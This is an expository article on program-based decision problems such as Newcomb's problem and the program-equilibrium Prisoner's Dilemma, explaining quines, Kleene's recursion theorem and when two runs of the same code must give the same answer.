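# Programs That Know Their Own Source Code: Quines and Exact Self-Matching in Prediction Problems

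## Decision problems in which the players are programs

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among its options, given what it believes and values. In the usual textbook problem, the outcome depends on the agent's choice and on some state of the world, such as the weather, that has nothing to do with how the agent thinks. In a smaller family of problems, the outcome depends on the agent's choice and on another party, who forecasts that choice or reads the instructions the agent will follow. Such problems stay vague for human agents, because nobody can write down the instructions a person follows. They become exact when the agent is a computer program, because its behaviour follows from its input and its source code, a text that other programs can read, compare or run.

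Most of the literature turns on two problems, Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Newcomb's problem as a program

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes an agent who faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and a closed box holding either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take only the closed box or take both. A predictor has already forecast the choice, and put $1 million in the closed box if it forecast that the agent would take only that box. Otherwise, it left the closed box empty. The agent knows all this and knows that the predictor is reliable.

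| | Predictor forecast "closed box alone" | Predictor forecast "both" |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The dominance argument favors taking both boxes, because doing so pays $1,000 more in each column and the agent cannot now change which column it is in. The opposing argument relies on the correlation between choices and forecasts. Suppose the predictor is right with probability R, whichever choice the agent makes. An agent who takes one box can then expect R × $1,000,000, and an agent who takes both can expect (1 − R) × $1,001,000 + R × $1,000. The first amount is larger when R exceeds 0.5005, so the two arguments conflict even if the predictor is only slightly better than a coin toss.

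Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that a near-perfect predictor of human participants would have to simulate their thoughts in detail, and that quantum physics rules out a perfect copy of a person's physical state. A participant running on an ordinary digital computer is much easier to predict, because engineers design such machines so that their state can be duplicated. If the participant's surroundings are artificial too, the predictor can run the duplicate in the same surroundings on a faster machine and read off the answer. Neal sets this case aside because the standard problem concerns human beings, and doubts that the right choice for a program must also be the right choice for a person. However, only the program case can be written out in full.

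The LessWrong user cousin_it did so in a forum post, *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (2010), with a short Python function that calls the agent once to fill the closed box and again to pay out. With the predictor as a separate function, the same idea looks like this:

```
def predictor(agent, problem):
    return run(agent, problem)      # "one" or "both"

def world(agent, problem):
    if predictor(agent, problem) == "one":
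        closed_box = 1000000
    else:
        closed_box = 0

    choice = run(agent, problem)
    if choice == "one":
        return closed_box
    return closed_box + 1000
```

Here `agent` is the agent's source code, `problem` is the input that describes the situation, and `run` is an interpreter that executes source code on an input. If the agent returns "one", the predictor's run returns "one" and the closed box gets $1 million. The second run also returns "one", and the function pays $1,000,000. If the agent returns "both", the first run leaves the closed box empty and the second collects $1,000. A deterministic agent can get only these two payoffs, because the other two in the table, $1,001,000 and $0, require the two runs to return different answers.

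A predictor can work without running the agent. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) presents a related problem with a function called `Omega_Predict` and leaves its body unspecified, so the agent has to inspect the code and judge how accurate the predictor is. If the function guesses from the agent's age or home town, the program above no longer describes the problem, and all four payoffs are possible again.

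### Why a copy gives the same answer

A computation is deterministic if its complete state, or configuration, at one step fixes its configuration at the next. A configuration consists of the memory contents, the position in the program and the input not yet read. Two runs of the same deterministic program on the same input begin in the same configuration, so their second configurations are also the same, then their third, and so on. Either both runs halt after the same number of steps with the same output, or neither halts. This holds even if one run happened yesterday on a faster machine, or if one run moves real money and the other only sets up a box.

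The argument requires "input" to include everything that reaches the program from outside, such as the time read from a clock or the seed of a random number generator. The argument fails if the program draws fresh randomness from a physical source in each run. An agent that tosses a fair coin each time `world` runs it will get each of the four outcomes in Newcomb's table a quarter of the time, for an average of $500,500.

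Neal considers a predictor that simulates the participant three times and predicts the majority choice. If every run takes one box with the same probability, chosen in advance, the best probability is about 0.99983, which earns eight cents more on average than always taking one box. Neal concludes that it is a mistake to treat the real participant and the simulated ones as a single person who must choose alike. That is correct for agents that randomise, but runs of a deterministic program on the same input do choose alike.

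An agent that recognises an exact copy of itself can predict the copy's output without analysing or running it. Working out what an unfamiliar program will do can take as long as running it, and the run may never end. But an exact copy given the same input returns whatever the agent returns. The agent learns this before it knows what its own answer will be, so it can use the fact in making its choice.

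### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the program game

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write programs to play a repeated version. They used what they call the traditional payoffs: 5 for defecting against a cooperator (T, temptation), 3 each for mutual cooperation (R, reward), 1 each for mutual defection (P, punishment) and 0 for cooperating with a defector (S, the "sucker's payoff").

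| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each cell lists the row player's payoff first. Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects, so it is better either way. But two players who reason like this get 1 each when they could have had 3. The dilemma closely resembles Newcomb's problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version between "psychological twins", who think alike and know it. For each twin, the other's move serves as the forecast, because it matches the twin's own move without being caused by it.

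J. V. Howard (1988) set out the argument that fully rational players in the same situation must reach the same decision, just as two good students given the same sum reach the same answer. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) quote this argument in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* and note that a looser version, which requires only that the players have similar minds, is controversial among decision theorists. No assumption about rationality is needed for two identical deterministic programs with the same input, because they give the same answer even if both are badly written.

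A program game makes room for players to use such facts. Instead of choosing an action, each player submits a program. Each program receives the source code of the other as input, must halt, and returns an action, here C for cooperate or D for defect. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, write run(p ‖ q) for the action that program p returns when it reads program q. If the players submit p and q, the pair of actions is

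(run(p ‖ q), run(q ‖ p)),

and the table above turns it into payoffs. If both players submit the same text p, both entries are run(p ‖ p). The result is then (C, C) or (D, D), worth 3 each or 1 each, and nobody gets 5 or 0. As in Newcomb's problem, half the table has dropped out.

R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988 studied games of this kind before Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) gave them their standard form. The paper starts from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that programs can read and compare. In its example, two programmers must each decide whether to open their private disk space to public use. Both gain if both open it, but each does best by keeping their own closed while the other's is open. Each submits a program to a shared computer, and each program can read the other before deciding. The simplest useful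 program, which later authors named CliqueBot, cooperates only if the other program's text is identical to its own.

Requiring programs to halt rules out a strategy that many people would try first, which is to run the opponent on one's own source code and see what it does. As LaVictoire and colleagues point out, two programs that do this never halt, because each simulates the other simulating it. Tennenholtz avoids this problem by using a programming language without loops, in which every program halts, and by giving a very bad payoff to anyone who submits a faulty program. Duclaux and colleagues allow only sets of programs in which every member halts on every other.

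Tennenholtz's language also lets a program take as input whether it is player 1 or player 2, so the same source code can act differently in each role. The setup assumes that each program can read all of the other's code. Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, call such full transparency rare in the real world and study players who see only a number measuring how similar they are.

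### Three rules for choosing

What an agent does with the knowledge that it faces a copy depends on its decision theory.

Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what they cause. In Newcomb's problem, the act cannot influence the forecast, which has already been made, so CDT recommends taking both boxes. Neal argues that CDT recommends taking only one box if the agent cannot tell whether it is the real participant or the predictor's simulation, because a simulation's choice to take one box causes the predictor to fill that box.

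*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) proposes timeless decision theory (TDT), in which an agent treats its decision as the output of an abstract computation. The agent chooses the output that would be best given that the same output appears wherever the computation runs. In Newcomb's problem, the computation runs in both the agent and the predictor's simulation, so a TDT agent takes only the closed box and receives the $1 million.

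Updateless decision theory (UDT) grew out of Wei Dai's post. For each possible output Y, an agent with source code S and input X works out what would happen in every program that calls S on X if those calls returned Y. It then returns the Y whose consequences it prefers. In the Newcomb program both calls return the same Y, so UDT takes one box as well. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) later proposed a closely related theory in which the agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function.

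The million dollars that one-boxers win does not persuade defenders of CDT. They think the problem rewards irrational people, and that an agent who took one box would still have done better with both, however accurate the predictor. Yudkowsky replies that this comparison requires imagining that the simulation and the agent give different answers, which the agent can see is impossible because both carry out the same computation. He grants that a TDT agent also imagines impossible worlds, since a deterministic program can give only one output, but the TDT agent does not yet know which of those worlds are impossible. The reply has force for identical programs, because the Newcomb program never pays the $1,001,000 that defenders of CDT say the agent could have won. It does not settle what "would have done better" ought to mean, and the two sides still disagree about that.

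### What an agent needs in order to use the fact

In cousin_it's program, the agent searches for proofs, up to a maximum length, of statements of the form "if `agent()` returns this action, `world()` returns this payoff". It then takes the action with the highest payoff it has found. The proofs are short because `world` calls the agent by name. A reader's comment under the post describes a harder case, in which the world contains two differently written versions of the agent and the agent knows its own code in a third form. Nothing in the world's code then refers to the agent, so the agent has to prove any connection between that code and itself.

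A predictor's code or an opponent's submission may contain the agent's own source code, but it usually has no label saying so, and the agent has to check. To do this, the agent needs its own source code to compare with the other text. Tennenholtz's language has a built-in expression for "my program"; elsewhere the program has to produce the text itself, and a program that can do so is called a quine. The agent also needs a test of sameness. Character-by-character equality is the strictest test and the easiest to state, but it rejects a rewritten version that behaves identically, and it does not check whether the two runs receive the same input. The test also has to finish. Both texts take up memory and every comparison takes steps, so an agent that runs out of either before the last character has not established that the other program is a copy.

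## Writing a program that contains its own source code

An agent cannot hold its own source code in the most obvious way, as one long quoted string, but a small change to this approach works in every general-purpose language.

### Why a program cannot simply quote itself

Consider the simpler task of printing one's own source code. The Python program `print('hello')` prints the word hello. To print that program, a programmer can put it in quotation marks inside another print statement:

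```
print("print('hello')")
```

The program `print("print('hello')")` outputs `print('hello')`, which is the earlier program rather than its own source. Quoting the new program inside another `print` gives a longer program with the same defect. A program of this form is always at least nine characters longer than the string it prints, however long that string is, because it also contains `print("` and `")`.

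Two programs that try to describe each other run into the same regress. *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (Imamura, 2026) considers two servers, A and B, that must each verify the other's code before they exchange confidential data. Each could store a hash of the other's code, a short fingerprint computed from the text. But writing B's hash into A changes A's hash, so the hash stored in B must be updated, which changes B's hash, and so on without end.

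In both cases the programmer is trying to put a complete copy of the program's text inside the text itself. The program only needs to store enough to rebuild its text when it runs.

### A template with a gap

The blog post research!rsc's *Zip Files All The Way Down* (2010) describes the trick as writing a string that holds the whole program except for the string itself, and then inserting the string into itself. Suppose the program is to have two lines. The first stores a string under the name `s`, and the second prints something made from `s`:

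```
s = (gap)
print(s % s)
```

These two lines, with the gap left open, are the template. Python's `%` operator fills gaps in strings. Where the string on its left contains `%r`, the operator inserts the value on its right, complete with quotation marks, in the form in which a programmer would type it. Two percent signs in the template produce one in the result, and `\n` inside a quoted string stands for a line break. Typed as a Python string, the template is therefore `'s = %r\nprint(s %% s)'`. Putting that string in the gap gives the finished program, which appears in University of Waterloo's *Recursion Theorem*, a set of course notes:

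```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

When Python runs the first line, `s` becomes a string of 20 characters, because Python reads `\n` as one character, a line break. The second line works through those 20 characters from left to right.

| Read from `s` | Printed | Characters printed |
|---|---|---|
| `s = ` | `s = ` | 4 |
| `%r` | `'s = %r\nprint(s %% s)'` | 23 |
| line break | line break | 1 |
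| `print(s ` | `print(s ` | 8 |
| `%%` | `%` | 1 |
| ` s)` | ` s)` | 3 |
| end of `s` | line break, which `print` always adds | 1 |

The 23 characters in the second row are an opening quotation mark, the 6 characters `s = %r`, a backslash and an n, the 13 characters `print(s %% s)`, and a closing quotation mark. The output and the file are both 41 characters long and match at every position. The file's first line has 27 characters and a line break, and its second has 12 and a line break.

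The regress stops because `s` contains a two-character mark in place of a quoted copy of itself, and Python makes the copy when the program runs. The program uses `s` twice, once as the template and once as the value that fills it.

Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "quine" in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) in honour of the logician Willard Van Orman Quine, who studied a similar construction in English. Putting Quine's phrase "yields falsehood when preceded by its quotation" after its own quotation forms a sentence that refers to itself without the word "this".

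### From printing the text to using it

Writing a program that prints its own source code began as a puzzle. In the Turing Award lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) recalls college students competing to write the shortest self-reproducing program, usually in FORTRAN. The lecture's example, written in C, is far too long to win such a contest. Thompson chose it because another program can easily write it and because it can include any amount of extra text, or "excess baggage", which it reproduces along with the rest. Thompson used this second property to hide code in a compiler.

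The baggage can also be instructions that use the text. Tychonievich (2012) sketches a quine that stores its text in a variable called `thisProgram` and passes it to another function. The Python program below stores its text as `me`, reads a second text from its input, and prints 1 if the two are identical and 0 if they are not:

```
import sys
s = 'import sys\ns = %r\nme = s %% s\nother = sys.stdin.read()\nprint(int(other == me))\n'
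me = s % s
other = sys.stdin.read()
print(int(other == me))
```

The third line does what the print statement did in the short example, but stores the result in memory. The template now ends in `\n` because the file ends with a line break, which `print` no longer adds. The program prints 1 when given its own file as input, and 0 if the input has one extra space anywhere.

Typing every instruction twice is tedious, and a short function can do it instead. A page of notes from UC Riverside describes a generator that takes any Python code and returns a program that begins by storing its own text. One way to write it is:

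```
def with_own_text(body):
    template = 's = %r\nme = s %% s\n' + body.replace('%', '%%')
    return template % template
```

The programmer writes `body` as if the variable `me` already held the finished program's source code. For example, calling the function on `'print(len(me))\n'` returns a three-line program that prints 70, its own length in characters. Arbital's *Quine* makes the general point that any program that operates on a string has a quining counterpart that takes no input and performs the same operation on its own source code.

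### Kleene's recursion theorem

The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that every general-purpose programming language, not just Python, allows a program to contain its own source code. His theorem concerns computable functions f of two arguments, and *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) suggests reading the first argument as code and the second as data.

**Theorem.** For every computable function f(x, y) there is a program e such that, for every input y,

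e(y) = f(e, y).

The two sides also count as equal if neither ever finishes. On the left, e is a program running on y, while on the right it is text that f can inspect. A programmer can therefore write f for an unknown text x, and the theorem guarantees that some program behaves as f does when x is that program's own source code.

**Proof.** Let insert(p, x) be the text of a program that, given y, does what p does given x and y. Producing this text is a mechanical matter of writing x into p as a constant. Now consider the function g(x, y) = f(insert(x, x), y). It is computable, because f and insert are, so some program t computes it. Let e = insert(t, t). Then

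e(y) = t(t, y) = f(insert(t, t), y) = f(e, y).

The first step follows from what insert does, the next from what t computes, and the last from the definition of e. ∎

Each part of the proof has a counterpart in the five-line program.

| In the proof | In the Python program |
|---|---|
| x, the value that t still needs | the variable `s` |
| t, a program waiting for x | the template, with its gap open |
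| insert(x, x) | `s % s` |
| e = insert(t, t) | the finished file, and the value of `me` |
| y | `other` |
| f(e, y) | `int(other == me)` |

The match is slightly inexact because Python cannot run the template until its gap is filled, whereas the proof treats t as a complete program that takes x as an input.

The University of Waterloo notes prove the theorem for Turing machines by joining three machines that run in turn. The first writes a description of the other two onto the tape. The second uses that description to work out the first machine's description, then combines them into a description of the whole. The third can be any machine, and it starts with the complete description on the tape. In the Python program, the three machines correspond to the line that sets `s`, the line that sets `me`, and the lines that use `me`. The University of South Carolina's *self reference* stresses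 that no Turing machine starts with its own description on the tape. The combined machine produces its description during the first part of its run.

The proof shows how to construct e, and the function `with_own_text` implements that construction in Python. Imamura built a larger version using Raymond Smullyan's form of the theorem, which covers several programs at once. Every program in the family can rebuild the source code of every other, so the two servers can compute each other's hashes when they run instead of storing them.

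Textbooks often state a variant by Hartley Rogers, which says that for every computable function f from programs to programs, some program e behaves the same as f(e). *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) points out that the two programs need not have the same text. If programs are numbered and f maps each program to the next one, no program is identical to the next, but some program behaves exactly like the next. Rogers's variant therefore guarantees only functional equivalence, so an agent that needs an exact match must use Kleene's version, in which f receives the text of e itself.

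Having its own source code does not give an agent a general way to predict its own output. The Waterloo notes prove this by contradiction. Suppose a program T could always decide correctly whether a given program accepts a given input. Then one could write a program M that reconstructs its own source code, runs T on that code and M's input, and does the opposite of what T predicted. T is wrong about M, so no such T exists.

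### What a quine costs

The five-line program has 162 characters, 86 in the quoted template and 76 elsewhere. The template repeats those 76 characters and needs ten more to write five line breaks as `\n`, double one percent sign, mark the gap, and add two quotation marks. The overhead is similar for longer programs, so a quine is a little more than twice as long as the same program without its template. A programmer can shorten a very long quine by storing the template in compressed form and expanding it during the run.

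The added length is greater for families of programs, because each member stores templates for all the others. In one of Imamura's tests, a 0.9-kilobyte template for two programs produced two programs of 3.4 kilobytes each. If the templates have total length T, the length of each of the k programs grows in proportion to T, and their combined length grows in proportion to kT.

Rebuilding the text takes time proportional to its length, since Python passes over the template once to quote it and once to fill the gap. This is fast on ordinary hardware. Imamura's programs took about 0.07 seconds to rebuild and hash another program's source code, close to the shortest time the measurement could resolve. The time is more noticeable in minimal languages. In *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability*, Neil Jones (2013) tested a related construction in a language whose programs read their data one symbol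 at a time. Even a small program needed between 20,000 and 40,000 steps to copy itself before it read its input. An agent that can run only a limited number of steps has to reserve enough for this copying before it can begin any comparison.

Running the rebuilt text can take far longer than producing it. Jones recounts a 1989 experiment in which a program computed factorials by obtaining its own text and having an interpreter run it on the next smaller number. Each interpreter ran inside the previous one, and the running time grew exponentially with the number. An agent that only compares its text with another avoids this delay because it never runs the copy.

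### Reading a file, or receiving the code

A program on an ordinary computer can often open the file that contains it and read the text. Loyola Marymount University's *Quine Programs* rules this out by definition, since a quine must compute its source code without stepping outside itself. Reading the file also assumes that the file exists where the program runs, that the program can find and read it, and that nobody has changed it since the program started. Compiled programs often run on machines that do not hold their source code. These assumptions matter in a decision problem because a predictor that simulates the agent may not provide a file system.

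A game can instead give each program its own text as an extra argument. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) generally assumes that every program has direct access to its own source code, but notes that all the same results hold without this assumption if players write quines. This works because Kleene's theorem turns a program that computes f(x, y) from its own text x and the opponent's text y into one that needs only y. According to Oesterheld, R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and Ariel Rubinstein in 1998 had already discussed quines for this purpose.

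Giving a program its source code as an argument keeps the program short and removes the template, but the program then depends on whoever supplies the code. A CliqueBot that receives its code this way and one that rebuilds it have different texts, so they fail the exact match and defect against each other, although they follow the same rule. Players who want to cooperate have to agree on one method.

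A language can also provide the text through a built-in expression, as Tennenholtz's does. The 1989 experimenters solved their factorial problem by adding a constant whose value is the text of the running program. The interpreter always has that text, so looking up the constant takes almost no time, and computing a factorial then took time proportional to the number. But every program had to run under an interpreter, which slowed all of them considerably. Neil Jones calls adding the constant "somewhat inelegant".

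A quine requires only that the language can store a string, quote it and insert it into another, and that the interpreter follows the rules of the language. It is therefore the natural choice for an agent that may run inside someone else's simulation.

### Mistakes that spoil the match

A quine that is wrong by one character is useless for exact matching, and such errors are easy to make. Many involve quotation marks. If the programmer encloses the template of the two-line quine in double quotation marks, Python accepts it, but `%r` prints single ones, so the output differs from the file in two places. C has no equivalent of `%r`, and C programmers often avoid errors with quotation marks by printing the double quotation mark from its character code, 34.

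Other errors come from characters with two written forms. A tab typed directly into the template comes out as `\t`. A percent sign that should have been doubled makes Python look for a second value to insert, and the program stops with an error.

Spaces and line breaks are harder to notice. A space after the closing quotation mark on the first line, perhaps copied from a web page, makes the file 42 characters long while the output stays at 41. Even careful authors can get the final line break wrong. The Loyola Marymount University page has a Python quine for files that do not end in a line break. Its print statement includes `sep=""`, which is meant to suppress the final line break, but `sep` controls what Python prints between values. Removing the final line break requires `end=""`, so the quine prints one character too many.

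Such differences are easy to miss by eye, but a file-comparison tool such as `diff` will find them. Running the faulty program and saving its output as the new source often fixes the problem. For instance, the version with double quotation marks prints a correct quine that uses single ones.

The most serious mistake is to edit the code but not the template. The program still runs, but `me` now holds the old version's text. Suppose a player makes this mistake with a CliqueBot and submits it against the unedited version. The edited program compares its opponent with the old text, finds a match and cooperates. The unedited program finds that its opponent's text differs from its own and defects. With the usual payoffs, the edited program gets 0 and the other gets 5. Two copies of the edited program defect against each other, because neither matches the old text, and get 1 each.

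Generating the template from the code prevents this. Evan Jones (2010) did so when reconstructing Thompson's example in *Ken Thompson's "Trusting Trust" Quine*. Jones wrote the working part of the program first and had a script turn it into the stored data. Jones then compiled and ran the result, compiled and ran its output, and checked that the two outputs were identical. After later edits, the programmer can rerun the script.

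### When the self-description is false

Generating the template protects against careless mistakes, but the program still gets `me` from data that somebody put there. If that person put in a description of a different program, can the program find out?

The program cannot verify from the inside that `me` holds its own source code. Suppose a second program, D, consists of the five-line program, E, plus a sixth line that reverses the answer. D's template is the same as E's, so D rebuilds E's text and treats it as its own. Until D reaches the sixth line, it goes through the same steps as E with the same values in memory. A check added to the first five lines and to the template would therefore return the same result in both programs, even though `me` is correct in E and wrong in D.

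A program can reject a false description of its source code by comparing that description with the one it builds from its own template. This check is reliable only if the template is correct. Keeping several copies of the template would reveal accidental damage to one of them, but not the same change made to all of them.

The construction's guarantee is conditional because Kleene's theorem is about the text e. If the running program is e, unaltered, and the interpreter works correctly, then `me` equals e in every run, on every machine and for every input, including runs inside a predictor's simulation. Anyone who has the file can confirm that it satisfies the condition by computing `s % s` and comparing the result with the whole text, but the program itself must assume that it does.

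How much this matters depends on who might have altered the program. In a program game, the shared computer gives each player the other's actual text, so a false template misleads only the program that contains it. E receives D's six lines and detects that they differ from its own five. Tampering is worse for an agent that faces a predictor. D would mistake a simulation of E for a simulation of itself and expect the simulation's answer to equal its own, even though the sixth line makes the two differ.

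Detecting the difference requires something outside the program to read its code. A built-in expression for the running program's text would do this, since in D it would return all six lines. Imamura describes another method for programs on secure hardware. The hardware or operating system hashes the code it has loaded and signs the hash. The program rebuilds its own source code, computes the hash that this code should have, and compares the two. If they match, the stored description fits the running program, provided that a trusted part of the system measured the code. In Imamura's demonstration, each Python program measured its own file, so a valid signature did not prove that the file was the code in use. Even a sound measurement has limited value against an attacker, who can delete the comparison or ignore its result. Imamura presents the check as a way to catch faulty builds and mismatched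 installations, not as a defence for an already compromised program.

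## Deciding what must match: text, input, memory and limits

Two machines can run identical source code and still give different answers, because a program's output also depends on its input, the initial contents of memory, any random bits, the interpreter and the compute budget. An agent inferring another run's answer from its own has to consider all of these.

### What fixes the output of a run

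A run's configuration consists of its memory contents, its position in the program and its unread input. It also includes random bits if they are treated as unread input that was generated in advance. *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (2024) uses the standard term "instantaneous description" for the configuration of a Turing machine.

A budget limits a run to at most T steps and M bits of memory. If the program has not halted within these limits, the machine stops it and returns a default output. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) defines agents with limited resources this way. Its memory limit covers the agent's source code as well as its working memory, so even an extra comment in the code reduces the working memory available.

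The interpreter is a function, step(c, b), that takes a configuration c and the number of steps left, b, and returns the next configuration. Including b lets programs check how many steps they have left.

**Proposition.** Two runs give the same output if they have the same program text, starting memory, input, random bits, interpreter, budget and default output.

**Proof.** Call the configurations of one run c₀, c₁, c₂, … and those of the other d₀, d₁, d₂, …. The interpreter builds the starting configuration from the text, memory, input and random bits, so c₀ = d₀. Now suppose that cᵢ = dᵢ. Both runs have T − i steps left, so

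cᵢ₊₁ = step(cᵢ, T − i) = step(dᵢ, T − i) = dᵢ₊₁.

By induction, the configurations agree for as long as the runs last. The runs therefore either halt together with the same output or exceed the budget together and return the default. ∎

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The program `print("one")` ignores its input, so two runs with different inputs still agree. An agent that finds a mismatch cannot apply the proposition, but the two answers may still be the same.

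### Dropping one condition at a time

Each row of this table changes one condition and keeps the others fixed. In the programs, `memory` stores data between runs, and `bit()` returns the next random bit.

| Condition | Program | One run | Other run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | `print("one")` or `print("both")` | one | both |
| Starting memory | `print("one" if memory["runs"] == 0 else "both")` | `runs` is 0: one | `runs` is 1: both |
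| Input | `print("one" if input() == "test" else "both")` | input `test`: one | input `real`: both |
| Random bits | `print("one" if bit() == 0 else "both")` | bit 0: one | bit 1: both |
| Interpreter | `print("one" if 3/2 == 1 else "both")` | Python 2: one | Python 3: both |
| Budget | `sum(range(10**7)); print("one")` | 10⁹ steps: one | 10⁶ steps: the default, here both |

The interpreter row works because Python 2 rounds 3/2 down to 1, while Python 3 gives 1.5. In the last row, the program adds up ten million numbers before it answers, which takes more than a million steps.

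Memory is easy to overlook because it does not appear in the source code or in the problem. In *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, a blog post about Newcomb's problem, the narrator decides by counting the letters in some memories of camp: "Camp Kirkville, Andrew, candy bar". There are 27, an odd number, so the narrator takes one box. A predictor who thought Andrew was named Simon would count 26 and predict that the narrator would take both. *Towards a New Decision Theory* needs no separate condition for memory because it treats everything the agent remembers or senses as part of the agent's input.

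### The same text with unequal budgets

Consider an agent that looks for an argument for taking one box and takes both if it runs out of time:

```
def agent(problem):
    for argument in all_arguments(problem):
        if supports_one_box(argument):
            return "one"
        if steps_left() < 1000:
            return "both"
```

The predictor runs this code with a budget of 10⁶ steps, and the real agent has 10⁹. Suppose the search needs 20 million steps to reach the argument. The simulation gets close to its limit and returns "both", so the predictor leaves the closed box empty. The real agent keeps searching, finds the argument, takes only the closed box and gets $0. Two runs that satisfy the proposition can never produce this payoff.

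The result depends on how long the search takes:

| Steps needed to find the argument | Simulation | Real agent | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than about 10⁶ | one | one | $1,000,000 |
| Between about 10⁶ and 10⁹ | both | one | $0 |
| More than about 10⁹ | both | both | $1,000 |

If the budgets were swapped, the agent in the middle row would receive $1,001,000, because the simulation would find the argument and the agent would not.

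In the middle row, the agent wrongly assumes that the predictor's run returns whatever the agent returns. It assumes this because the two texts are identical, and its argument for taking one box depends on it. If the agent compared budgets as well as texts, it would find 10⁶ for one and 10⁹ for the other and have no grounds for the assumption. Unless it found another argument for one box, it would then take both and get $1,000.

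Computing budgets can differ even when every program has the same time limit. Orseau and Ring describe an earlier proposal by Russell, in which an agent runs for a fixed period, such as 0.01 seconds, at a time. A machine a thousand times faster completes a thousand times as many steps in that period, so the limit has to be a number of steps for two runs to match.

A similar problem came up in the discussion under the LessWrong post *Problematic Problems for TDT*. In one of the post's games, the predictor simulates a TDT agent facing ten boxes and puts $1 million in the box that the simulated agent is least likely to take. If several boxes tie, it uses the lowest-numbered one. An agent that chooses among all ten at random wins a tenth of the time.

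One participant thought of a way to do better. The agent starts computing the googolth (10¹⁰⁰th) digit of pi and takes box 1 if the digit is even and box 2 if it is odd. If it runs out of time, it picks one of those two boxes at random. The predictor has unlimited resources, so its simulation finishes the calculation and always takes the same box, say box 1. The money then goes into box 2. The real agent runs out of time and has to guess, so it wins with probability 1/2.

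The participant who suggested this called it cheating. Another replied that a strategy X with a time limit t should count as a separate agent, X-t, and that the predictor should simulate X-t. If the simulation has the same time limit as the agent, it also runs out of time and picks box 1 or 2 at random. Boxes 3 to 10 then tie at zero probability of being picked, so the money goes into box 3 and the agent never wins.

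### Writing the limit into the source code

If a programmer writes the search limit into the source as a constant, programs with the same text have the same limit, so comparing the text also covers the limit. The program that cousin_it describes in *AI cooperation in practice* has such a constant, `nmax`. It gets its own source code by quining and searches every proof up to length `nmax` for one showing that it returns 1. If it finds one, it returns 1. Otherwise it does the same for 2 and then for 3, and it returns 0 if all three searches fail.

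In the Newcomb example, the programmer could replace `steps_left()` with a fixed number of arguments to try, chosen so that the whole run takes at most 900,000 steps. Both runs would then stop at the same point, although one machine allows a thousand times as many steps as the other. In general, unequal step limits make no difference if the program halts within the smaller one and never checks how many steps it has left. But this agent can no longer find the argument that takes 20 million steps, so it gets $1,000, which is better than $0 but much less than $1 million.

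Raising the constant to 50 million would not help, because the predictor's machine would still stop the simulation after 10⁶ steps. A constant in the source can make a program stop early, but it cannot make a machine run it longer. In the *Lucky Omega Problem*, a forum post about a contest between programs, the predictor Omega stops any program that exceeds a step limit and treats its output as empty. In the Newcomb program given earlier, any forecast other than "one" leaves the closed box empty, so an agent whose simulation Omega cut off would again take only the empty box. Orseau and Ring drop the time limit from their definition once the environment computes the agent, because the environment then determines how much computation the agent gets.

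A constant such as `nmax` can also allow a large number of steps, since it limits the length of a proof and not the time spent searching. Even with an alphabet of two symbols, there are 2,147,483,646 strings of up to 30 symbols. An agent limited to 10⁹ steps could not list them all, let alone check which are proofs.

### A problem statement that refers to itself

Matching the input is harder when the predictor tells the agent about the simulation. In the first game in *Problematic Problems for TDT*, Omega announces that it has run "a simulation of this problem as presented to an agent running TDT". Omega put $1 million in the closed box if the simulated agent took one box, and nothing if it took both. A TDT agent can reason as in Newcomb's problem if the simulated agent heard the same announcement. If the simulated agent heard a different one, the inputs differ and the proposition does not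 apply.

An announcement that spells out what the simulated agent heard must therefore contain its own text. This is the regress that stops a program from quoting itself, and a template with a gap solves it again:

```
t = 'I ran your source code on the text you get by filling the gap in %r with its own quotation.'
x = t % t
```

Omega gives the announcement `x` to both the simulation and the real agent. The announcement quotes `t`, and filling the gap in `t` with a quotation of `t` produces `x`. The agent can do this substitution and compare the result with the announcement it received. If they are equal, and Omega is honest, the simulation had the same input.

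Code can refer to the problem by name instead. One participant in the discussion sketched a version in which each agent receives the source code of a payoff function and tries to maximise the function's return value. A TDT agent receives the code of a function called `tdt_utility`, and code can use that name without quoting the whole function.

Other participants disagreed about whether the game makes sense. One objected that the result of the simulation is part of the problem that Omega simulates, and that the English description does not guarantee a solution. The objector compared this to Gödel's work, where a formal system can express statements about itself only because Gödel constructed a precise way to do so. Another participant answered that the problem is well specified because Omega does not tell the agent its own output in advance. This participant offered to take any program for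 the agent and write a program for Omega and its surroundings, with both the simulation and the real choice finishing in finite time.

The answer is right about the game as the post describes it. Omega needs to produce an announcement, run the agent on it, set up the boxes and run the agent on the same announcement again. The template provides the announcement, and both runs end if the agent has a finite budget.

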